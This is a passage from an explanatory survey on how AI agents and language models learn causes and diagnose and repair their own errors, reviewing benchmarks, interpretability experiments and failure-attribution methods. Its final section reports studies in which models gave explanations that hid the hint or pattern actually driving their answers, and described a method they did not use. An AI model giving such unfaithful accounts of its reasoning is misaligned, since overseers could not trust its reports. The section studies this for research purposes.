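One network sorts each state of the environment into one of a few types, and another gives the probability of every possible arrow for that type. The agent then chooses interventions using a curiosity reward, which is the total entropy of those probabilities. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit to the reward, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.47. After setting a variable Xᵢ, the agent calculates

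Δ = log P(next Xⱼ | state, do(Xᵢ = x)) − log P(next Xⱼ | state)

A positive Δ means that knowing about the intervention made the next value of Xⱼ easier to predict, so the agent raises the probability of an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ. Training also penalises arrows to keep the graphs simple.

The reward measures how uncertain the agent is, whereas expected information gain measures how much a test is expected to reduce that uncertainty. The agent might therefore keep pursuing an arrow that no available action can test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some states may be unreachable and that real interventions have costs, which their agent ignores.

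Their main test, Chemical, has ten objects that can each take five colours. Changing one object's colour can change the colours of others, and which objects affect which depends on whether a particular object is red. In the "fork" and "chain" versions, the environment switches to a simpler graph of that shape when that object is red. The table shows how accurately three methods predicted the next state when some objects' colours were corrupted. FCDL is an earlier method that also learns different graphs for different situations but does not seek out interventions.

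| Version and number of corrupted objects | Curious agent | FCDL | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 | 63.2% | 57.8% | 31.1% |
| Fork, 4 | 50.5% | 49.3% | 30.4% |
| Fork, 6 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 32.4% |
| Chain, 2 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 28.7% |
| Chain, 4 | 49.8% | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| Chain, 6 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 24.2% |

Both methods with several graphs did much better than the plain network. The curious agent beat FCDL by only 1 to 5.4 points, while each method's results varied by about 4 to 14 points across eight runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence for learning a separate graph for each kind of situation, but weaker evidence for the new way of exploring. When Zhao and colleagues removed either of the agent's new components, accuracy fell by up to 15 points in ten of twelve comparisons and rose slightly in the other two.

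The agent also earned the highest rewards when it used its model to plan. In a second environment, a robot arm moved a ball that was attracted to a box only when both were red. The agent scored 3.19 there, compared with 2.85 for the best alternative.

### Easier repairs, but supplied variables

Explicit models have an advantage when a plan has many steps. If a plan depends on five models that are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, it will work only 59 percent of the time. AERA records which model made each prediction, so if it can observe the result of every step, it can find the faulty model and leave the other four unchanged. If intermediate steps are hidden, it may not be able to tell which model failed. People can also read the models and see, for instance, that the robot arm now ignores shape.

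In all these experiments, the designers chose the variables in advance. S1 received categories such as colour and object type, and the robot arm's objects came labelled with size and shape. Zhao and colleagues' agent learned which situations change the graph, but it started with a separate variable for each object. In the toothpaste shop, by contrast, most of the difficulty lies in realising that the competitor's price matters.

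None of these experiments included a large trained model for comparison. Language models have since learned to converse on almost any subject without a hand-written store of causal models, so fluent dialogue is no longer evidence that a system needs such a store. A better test would give both kinds of system an unfamiliar device, change one of its mechanisms, and count how many attempts each system needs to recover and how many other skills it loses.

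## What language models learn about causes

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Pearl's 2018 argument implies that this confines the model to association, because it fits patterns in a fixed body of data. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, illustrate why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest grades, and records from a million more students would show the same pattern. Finding out whether a struggling student should work less requires an experiment, or an expert who knows that able students finish quickly.

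Text is an unusual kind of data, though, because the expert has often written the answer down.

### Pearl's revision and the "causal parrots"

In 2023, Pearl conceded to Mackenzie that the restrictions of his three levels "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text can contain information from the higher levels. A report of a drug trial describes an intervention, and a coroner's verdict often depends on a counterfactual. The hierarchy theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a learner whose data include such reports.

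Judea Pearl tried ChatGPT on an example from *The Book of Why*. A captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire, and either shot would have killed the prisoner. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT's first answers rambled, but after more prompting it correctly answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl still thought ChatGPT had no causal model. He predicted that it would have to start from scratch on a question with the same structure about, say, inoculations.

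Matej Zečević and colleagues made a similar criticism in a paper that year, calling language models "causal parrots". Training data includes sentences such as "altitude affects temperature". A model trained on such a sentence often enough can repeat it by association, even if it cannot predict what would happen to a thermometer carried up a mountain. Correct answers about familiar causes are therefore poor evidence of causal understanding.

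Also in 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed that passive training can teach a learner how to experiment. They trained agents only to imitate an expert that first tested a small causal system and then used what it had found. When the agents could act for themselves, they ran experiments and used causal links that had never occurred in their training. A language model could do something similar after reading a few worked examples with explanations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) suggests why predicting words might teach these skills. Predicting the next words is practice in foreseeing consequences when a text describes an action and then its result, and practice in choosing actions when the text describes a situation and then what somebody did.

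All of these 2023 arguments concern models that are now several generations old, and they don't distinguish three abilities that later tests have mostly separated. Asked whether a shop should raise its price alone, a language model can recall from business books that customers compare prices, which would have been enough to prevent Charlie's mistake. Given the shop's graph and equations, it might compute that sales will fall in half of all months. In an unfamiliar market, it might discover the graph by changing prices and observing the results. The parrot objection is strongest against recall. To rule recall out, researchers replace the variable names with nonsense or make up the whole system.

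### Judgements about a stated graph

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models the questions that 48 students had answered in one of Rehder and Waldmann's experiments. Each question came with a short story about the economy, society or the weather, in which two independent causes could each produce the same effect. The models estimated the probability of one of these three events, from 0 to 100, given what the story revealed about the others. Because the stories state the causal graph, the task tests computation. The stories don't state how strong or how common the causes are, so there is no single correct number, but some patterns in the answers should hold whatever those values are.

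Like the students, the models rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. But most of the models did not learn two well-known human errors from human writing, both of which the students made. When the effect had occurred, the students rated one cause as only about 10 points less likely if the other was present than if it was absent. For most models the difference was much larger. Most models also treated the two causes as independent when given no information about the effect, and the students did not.

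Part of the difference may come from how people and models interpret the story. Dettki and colleagues fitted each set of answers with a small causal model in which the effect can also occur through unmentioned causes. People's answers implied more influence from such causes than most models' answers did. Such causes weaken explaining away. If burnt toast and shower steam always set off the smoke alarm and nothing else can, then when it sounds, the chance of burnt toast is 100 percent without a shower and 50 percent with one. If instead something unmentioned sets off the alarm on 30 percent of mornings, and toast and steam each do so only 60 percent of the time, the chances are 71 and 55 percent. A person who assumes there are unmentioned causes should therefore explain away only weakly, and the instructions didn't say whether to assume this. However, unmentioned causes of the alarm would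 not explain why people let one cause affect their estimate of the other before they know whether the alarm sounded.

Another version replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings, and a third inserted irrelevant sentences into the story. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers in every version. This counts against Pearl's prediction that a language model cannot apply a causal structure to new content, at least when the model is told the structure. Smaller and older models were less consistent, although reasoning step by step before answering helped many of them. All the questions used the same three-variable graph, and no students answered the versions with random names or irrelevant sentences.

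### Judging data that show no link

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have the illusion of causality. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients, whether each took a treatment and whether each recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. For example, 20 of 50 treated patients and 20 of 50 untreated patients might recover. Three models from 2024 rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

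| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Made-up treatments for made-up diseases got slightly higher ratings than real drugs, if anything, so the models were not simply recalling the reputation of real drugs. But the results are too weak to support Carro and colleagues' conclusion that the models probably reproduce causal language without understanding it. People gave a useless drug around 50 out of 100 in the coin-toss experiments, and nobody infers from this that people only repeat causal language. The scale was also one-sided, and the researchers did not ask the models to count the cases before answering.

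The scores are also weak evidence about current models, because Carro and colleagues tested no newer ones. There are signs of progress on related tasks, though. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal problems for data-analysis agents, the pass rate was 96 percent for GPT-6 and 81 percent for GPT-5.5. Such rankings depend heavily on the choice of tasks and scoring, and another ranking in the same work puts GLM 5.3 first.

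### Blicket detectors for language agents

A language model can run its own experiments if a program carries out the tests it specifies and returns the results. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) built an online blicket detector with four objects. Two were blickets, renamed "nexioms" so that neither people nor models could rely on what they knew about the original. Some machines turned on with either nexiom alone, while others needed both.

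The combination rule is harder. If one nexiom is enough to activate the machine, testing each object alone identifies all the nexioms in four tests. If the machine needs two, all four tests fail and 11 possibilities remain (six pairs, four sets of three, and all four objects together), so the learner then has to work through combinations.

| Learner | Fully correct, one nexiom enough | Fully correct, both needed |
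|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded on the combination rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fell short of the "top" human participants on the combination rule, but they define top participants as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

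The adults did better than earlier experiments would suggest. Of those who could choose their own tests, 82 percent identified the combination rule, compared with 69 percent of those who watched someone else's tests.

The simplest versions of this task have since become too easy to be informative. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) used them as a baseline, and every agent solved them in every run.

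### Predicting without finding the graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with more variables and with relationships that are not all-or-nothing. An agent studies imaginary crystals whose properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. The structural causal model that governs these effects is new each time. The agent reads earlier measurements, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another from its visible properties. It must also state the causal graph it has inferred.

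Yang and colleagues score the graph by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when the agent misses true arrows or draws false ones. With six variables, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting gave the following results.

| Evidence available | Correct predictions | F1 for the whole graph |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier measurements only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Measurements and the agent's own interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

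Without interventions, the model predicted well from a graph that was badly wrong. To predict a crystal's frequency from its visible properties, the agent needs only the equation for the frequency. Whether temperature affects radiation or the reverse doesn't affect this prediction, although it would matter to anyone trying to change the frequency by adjusting the temperature. Correct prediction therefore doesn't show that an agent has found the causal structure, just as Charlie could not have learned what a price rise would do from good sales forecasts under the old manager.

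The agents also tended to stop too soon. They used only about half of their permitted interventions in both successful and failed runs, and failed runs often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. In tasks with four variables, adding a step where the agent checked its hypothesis against the data raised correct predictions from 48 to 60 percent.

### Finding direct causes on a budget

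Models released in 2026 have done much better on some of these problems, but unevenly. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on a simulated version of the experiments that websites run on their users. Each model had to find which variables directly affect an outcome Y, and by how much. It could collect observations or run experiments until its budget ran out, and experiments used more of the budget. The variables had random names, so the models couldn't rely on recall.

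The main difficulty for language models is telling direct causes from indirect ones by holding the other variables fixed, which also troubled people in the experiments by Bramley and colleagues. Some models held these variables fixed without prompting, while others almost never did. On one set of problems, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, found exactly the right causes every time. Three models that never held the other variables fixed on their own began to do so after reading a five-step procedure, and then found the right causes 87, 73 and 40 percent of the time.

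In a second set of problems, the effects followed curves instead of straight lines, and agents had to estimate the shape of the curves. The table gives median results, where an error of 0 means a perfect estimate.

| Model | Instructions | Controlled experiments | Error in estimated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 9 | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Standard | 8 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Standard | 1 | 0.60 |
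| Qwen3.7 Plus | With a written strategy | 7 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 0 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With a written strategy | 9 | 0.25 |

With the written strategy, the weaker models experimented about as often as the stronger ones, but their estimates were still worse. Knowing to hold the other variables fixed is evidently only part of the skill.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94 percent of the errors on the straight-line problems to how agents designed their experiments rather than how they interpreted the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance is good evidence for this. The model found the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when the researchers supplied results from properly controlled experiments, compared with 9 of 15 when the other variables had been free to change.

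But the 94 percent figure depends on how errors are counted. An agent can also separate direct from indirect causes by statistical adjustment, comparing observed cases in which the other variables have similar values. This works here because the simulation has no hidden common causes. When Liu and colleagues credited agents with every answer that such an analysis of their purchased observations would have supplied, the share of errors due to poor experiments fell to 31 percent. In most of the other errors, the agent had the evidence but drew no answer from it. Most of the errors also came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the 94 percent figure mainly describes one model that is no longer among the strongest.

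The problems themselves were not difficult. On a small set of them, a fixed statistical script that used only observations found the right causes in nearly 99 percent of trials, with a fifth of the usual budget. Six language models together found them in a third of trials, mostly with larger budgets. A model that can write code could in principle write that script, but it would first have to identify the problem as one that calls for it.

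### Repairing a system with a hidden fault

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates answering a causal question from working out which question to ask. In one part of the benchmark, the task specifies the effect or decision of interest, and the agent collects data to answer the question. In the other, output has dropped in a system such as a greenhouse or data centre, and the agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so what the agent recalls about greenhouses can mislead it.

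Claude Opus 5.5 answered 94 percent of the main set of posed questions correctly with the best agent design. On the repair task, it both found a working repair and correctly explained the fault in only 17 percent of systems. GPT-6 Astra did both in 43 percent of systems, the highest rate of 12 models, but answered between 41 and 77 percent of the posed questions correctly, depending on the agent design. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90 percent of the questions correctly but almost never repaired a system.

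The kind of fault made a large difference. These figures count working repairs, whether or not the agent explained the fault correctly.

| What the repair requires | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the one control that reaches a hidden cause | 83% | 65% |
| Moving a control the opposite way from what the correlations suggest | 56% | 38% |
| Combining two controls that work mainly together | 61% | 3% |
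| Fixing two independent causes | 6% | 2% |
| Treating a subgroup differently and fixing a second cause | 6% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra attempted only six systems of each kind, three times each, so 6 percent means one success. Even so, no model could reliably repair the two hardest kinds. GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control in the helpful direction in about 90 percent of systems, but it tried a repair that worked in only about half of its investigations. In the rest, its attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Agents of every kind nearly always recommended a working repair once they had tried one.

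A simple script, which ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them, repaired 51 percent of the systems, compared with 53 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Correlation is a good guide to which controls to test, even when it is weak evidence of causation. But the script rarely identified the mechanism well, and it failed whenever a system had two independent causes.

Limited memory was part of the problem, since agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When they could see the whole history of the investigation, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correctly explained repairs rose from 41 percent in its first run to 56 percent. Some other models did not improve.

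### Training on simulated causal systems

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular patient under another treatment, so there are few correct answers for a model to learn counterfactual reasoning from. A simulation can supply any number of correct answers. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write structural causal models as short computer programs, adding one variable at a time, up to ten. Running a program gives the right answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual.

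They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters. It read a program, attempted questions about it, and learned from its own correct solutions, starting with two variables and working up to eight. The variables had four-letter nonsense names. For each question the model had to give the value of every variable, so guessing one correctly wasn't enough.

| Model | Correct, nonsense names | Correct, medical names |
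|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training more than doubled a very small model's score on new systems of the kind it had trained on, bringing it close to GPT-5.5. Its gain on programs about medicine, which it had not trained on, was about half as large in percentage points. It also improved on medical systems described in ordinary language and on separately made causal problems. Surprisingly, training on programs helped more with the ordinary-language descriptions than training on descriptions of nonsense systems did, and doing both in sequence helped most. But a slightly larger, newer model with no special training still did better on the medical programs.

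Another result is relevant to self-improvement. A 7-billion-parameter model learned about as much from simulations it wrote itself as from those written by GPT-5. Running the simulations produced the correct answers, so the model could learn from problems it couldn't yet solve reliably.

All of this is training in computation, because the model always received the complete set of equations and never had to find an unknown one. The study did not test whether the training would help an agent choose better experiments.

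### What happens inside the models

Correct answers alone cannot show whether a language model computes them from an internal representation of the situation. To test this, researchers can look for such a representation, then change it and see whether the answers change too.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a simple program that used the network's internal activity to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information about the board, they altered its activity to represent a different board. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game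 could have led to that board.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment on a full language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activity represented Texas before it answered. When the researchers replaced that activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is an intervention on the model in Pearl's sense, and it is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. But the model was recalling a fact about geography, and the board representation in the Othello model records the current position. Neither experiment found a representation of what causes what in the outside world.

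A network can also predict accurately while its internal picture is badly wrong. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from a network's routes contained many streets that do not exist, some passing over others. Forcing a detour at one turn in a hundred cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds. Networks trained on random wandering formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient routes, probably because they had seen a wider range of turns. Charlie's records had the same weakness as the efficient routes, since the old manager never did anything unusual.

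Vafa and colleagues followed this in 2025 with a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then looked for the formula that best matched its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned several rules of thumb that each worked for some orbits. Such rules can predict where a planet will be tomorrow, but they can't reliably predict what would happen if its sun suddenly became twice as heavy.

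These networks were small and had learned from one narrow kind of data. A large language model can also recite Newton's law, because people have written it down. The theorems on agents would lead us to expect the networks' failure, since a learner that only has to do well in familiar conditions can do so without learning the underlying law. The detours exposed the false map because they changed the conditions.

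## How well language-model agents find and repair their own errors

An agent that misunderstands its situation can still succeed if it finds and repairs its mistakes. This takes four steps, and causal knowledge matters more for some than for others.

1. Notice that something went wrong. The agent only has to compare the result with a test or with what it expected. Charlie can see that sales fell without knowing why.
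2. Locate the step that caused the failure. This is a causal question, because it asks whether the attempt would have gone better if that step had been different.
3. Choose a repair. The agent has to predict what a change will do, unless it can cheaply try several changes and test each one.
4. Avoid the error next time. Training can make an action less likely after repeated failures without identifying any cause. An agent that has to learn from a single failure, and apply the lesson somewhere new, needs to know what caused it.

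### Self-correction before and after reinforcement learning

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked language models to review their own answers to school maths problems, without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one review and 89 percent after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. The models could often improve a wrong answer but couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

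Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested whether models could find errors separately from whether they could repair them. They gave models worked solutions to logic and arithmetic puzzles and asked them to find the first mistake. GPT-4, the best of the models, found it only about half the time. But when told where the mistake was, a model could often reach the right answer just by writing a different version of that step and continuing from there.

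Reinforcement learning changed this. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Aviral Kumar found that imitating examples of good corrections worked poorly, partly because the mistakes in the examples were not the ones the model itself made. They then trained a model on its own pairs of attempts, with a bonus proportional to

r₂ − r₁

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second attempts. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earned extra, and spoiling a right answer cost extra. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on competition maths from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. After training, it raised accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 percent.

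DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, released in January 2025, mainly for correct final answers, with no special reward for corrections. During training, the model wrote longer solutions and rechecked them more often. Its score on a hard maths contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Better checking explains only part of that rise, and the model had sometimes rechecked its work before this training.

Later in 2025, Ken Tsui tested 14 models that lacked such training. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5 percent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models evidently had the necessary knowledge but did not use it without a cue. Models trained by reinforcement learning often write such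 words unprompted.

### Failures that raise no alarm

A coding agent can detect an error from a failed test, but many failures give no such signal. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. These agents often ended conversations politely without completing the task. A language model with 24 billion parameters classified 99 percent of the runs as failures. About 90 percent had failed, but the model's confidence did not help identify the rest.

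A monitor with no knowledge of the task did better by measuring how far the agent's internal activity strayed from its usual pattern in successful runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79 percent of the time, which is still too unreliable to act on alone. If 5 percent of runs failed and the monitor flagged 10 percent of the successful runs, three quarters of its alarms would be false.

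### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first large benchmark for locating the error behind a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of language-model agents tried to answer questions that required browsing the web or reading files. The task is to identify the agent responsible and the "decisive" step. This is the earliest step where taking a correct action instead, and adjusting the later actions to match, would have turned the failure into a success.

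Three experts judged what these replacements would have changed by reading the logs, without carrying any of them out. This took 84 hours in total, and the experts were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The best automatic methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs and the right step in only 14.2 percent.

Scores have risen since. On the runs by automatically assembled teams, Naagarajan and Streif report that GPT-4o names the right step 30 percent of the time and the best published system does so 52 percent of the time. On the longer runs by a hand-built team, the figures are 17 and 28 percent. Always naming the first step is right 16 percent of the time on the first set, and always naming the last step is right 12 percent of the time on the second. *DeFA* (2026) tested a method that reads the run one step at a time, using three different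 models. The method found the exact step in 22 to 27 percent of runs and came within three steps in about 60 percent.

Larger models are not consistently better at locating errors. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than one with 0.5 billion on the shorter runs, and leading commercial models only modestly beat much smaller ones on the longer runs. Training for the task seems to help more. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, which used reinforcement learning on about 2,500 labelled failures to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The trained model located errors more accurately than larger models without such training.

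Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. In the customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif looked for a step after which success was no longer possible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the job, and by convention the label marks where it stopped. Always naming the last step therefore matched the label up to 96 percent of the time. The share of failures with a step that ruled out success depends heavily on the agent and the task, and was 87 percent for GPT-4.1 on a telecoms task.

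Who&When Pro, a successor from 2026, uses errors that its makers inserted deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took successful runs, added one error to each, and kept the 12,326 cases in which the outcome changed to failure. Each label is therefore based on an actual intervention rather than a guess about the cause. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which often occur in groups. In another collection that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81 percent of the runs contained more than one error, with an average of four per run.

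### Replaying a run with one step changed

A more direct way to test a diagnosis is to restore the situation just before the suspect step, change that step, and let the agent continue. Rerunning the whole task is a poor substitute because the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change (*Beyond Skill Evolution*, 2026).

Suppose an agent has to refund a customer for a late delivery (the figures in this example are invented). At step 2, it is equally likely to open the current refund policy or an outdated one. If it opens the outdated one, it has a 20% chance of noticing before it pays. At step 5, it has to choose between two customers with the same name. It chooses correctly half the time and never notices a wrong choice. In the run that failed, it opened the outdated policy and then chose the wrong customer. An engineer replays the run many times from each of these steps.

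| Replay starts at | Success with the original action | Success with a corrected action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (policy) | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Step 5 (customer) | 0% | 20% | 20 points |

An agent sometimes succeeds on a second try even if the engineer changes nothing, so the success rate with the original action serves as a control. Correcting either step alone helps but doesn't guarantee success. An agent given the right policy may still choose the wrong customer, and it will probably still use the outdated policy if only the customer is corrected. If the engineer corrects both steps, the agent always succeeds.

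Who&When's rule would select step 2, because step 2 comes first and the rule assumes that all later actions are corrected too. But suppose the engineer replayed the run with the same random numbers, which is possible if they were recorded. After opening the right policy, the agent would still choose the wrong customer, and after choosing the right customer, it would still fail to notice the outdated policy, so neither correction alone would have saved this run. The same problem arises when two billiard balls are each enough to cause an outcome. Ordinary replays use new random numbers, so they measure how a change alters the odds from a given point onwards.

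Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used such replays to test 13 recent models. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, with refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and collected 62 failed runs by smaller "worker" models, averaging 66 steps each. The workers failed at least two of three fresh attempts at these tasks, so the failures were not just bad luck. Each tested model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The worker then continued from that step five times with the replacement and, as a control, five times with its original action.

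| Model proposing the repair | Gain in success over the control | Failures repaired in all five continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.3 points | 27 of 62 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.4 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4 | 24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.9 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 14 |

The ranking means little because no difference between two models was statistically reliable after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Claude Haiku 5.5 improved by 15 points to 47.4. GPT-6.1 Sol gained only about 5 points from a similar change, which could be chance. Every model could repair a substantial share of these failures with a single action, but there were five that no model could repair.

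In one case, a worker made several refunds correctly but then sent the customer an incomplete email or none at all. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and the worker then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five in the control. Claude Fable 5.1 instead had the worker look up an order at step 34, and the worker succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and the worker failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five in the control. A benchmark with only one correct label would have marked the repair at step 34 as wrong, even though it worked.

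A good repair doesn't always require knowing the right answer. In 17 of the failures, the worker never opened an attached image that held information it needed. Two of the tested models cannot read images, but they did about as well as the others on the tasks with images because they could tell the worker to open the image. They only needed to recognise that the missing information would have changed what the worker did.

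Replays can also help with the fourth step. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) branches off alternative versions of a coding agent's run during training. In one example, the agent's edit at turn 6 had a typo in an error message, and a hidden test failed. A branch with a slightly different edit at that turn passed. Training can then favour the better edit, whereas a single score for the whole run would also have penalised everything the agent did well. The agent doesn't have to work out what went wrong, because the training program tests the alternatives. But a single branch may pass or fail by chance, so the resulting credit can still be misleading.

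### Where the chance of success falls

Replaying a run from every step, without changing anything, shows when the agent's chance of success fell. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V of each point in a run as the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from there. A step's share of responsibility is the fall in V at that step divided by V at the start of the run. In the refund example, V starts at 30 percent, drops to 10 percent when the agent opens the outdated policy, and drops to zero when it chooses the wrong customer. Opening the outdated policy therefore accounts for two thirds of the responsibility, and choosing the wrong customer accounts for one third.

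Shen and colleagues measured V throughout 47 failed runs of a coding agent, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They then asked four OpenAI models to read each run and mark the first mistake. V did not fall at 66 percent of the steps the models marked, and only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step with the largest fall. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human engineer did so in only one of the ten, but when the researchers checked some of the steps the engineer had marked in failed runs, V did not fall at half of them.

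These results are less damning than they look, because V depends on how the agent usually acts. If the refund agent always opened the outdated policy, V would be 10 percent both before and after it did so. That step would be assigned no responsibility, but a judge would be right to mark it, because correcting it would raise the chance of success to 50 percent. A flat V shows that the step didn't lower the chance of success below what is usual for this agent, whereas replacing the action, as Canale and Soulis did, tests whether a better action was available.

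V is a good guide to when an agent should abandon a run and start again. Restarting where measurements of V favored it raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting where the models had marked a mistake didn't help. This method requires knowing only that the agent is unlikely to recover, not what it did wrong.

### Preventing an error before it happens

A model diagnosing a run after the fact has a great advantage because the run is already known to have failed. Canale and Soulis removed this advantage by having five models supervise runs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it. The researchers mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that would succeed.

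Four of the five models stepped in on at most 3 of the 25 good runs, and all five stepped in on nearly every failing run. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the success rate of failing runs by 45.5 points when it stepped in, almost as much as when it diagnosed them afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain fell from 45.2 points when it diagnosed runs afterwards to 30.6 when it stepped in during them. It often stepped in early and told the worker to read something, but the worker could still make the same mistake later.

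DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced many of the failed runs itself, yet as a supervisor it raised the success rate of failing runs by 43.5 points. This suggests that a model can often catch its own errors when asked to stop and check, as does Tsui's result with the word "Wait". However, DeepSeek reasoned at length before each decision, so part of the benefit may come from the extra thinking rather than the change of role.

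### Whether models know why they acted

An agent could skip much of this work if it could report why it had done something. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested such reports by giving models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose A too often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic researchers used a similar method on reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer only when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

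A model's explanation can also describe the wrong method. Another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. It probably learned to explain addition from text written by people and learned to do addition separately.

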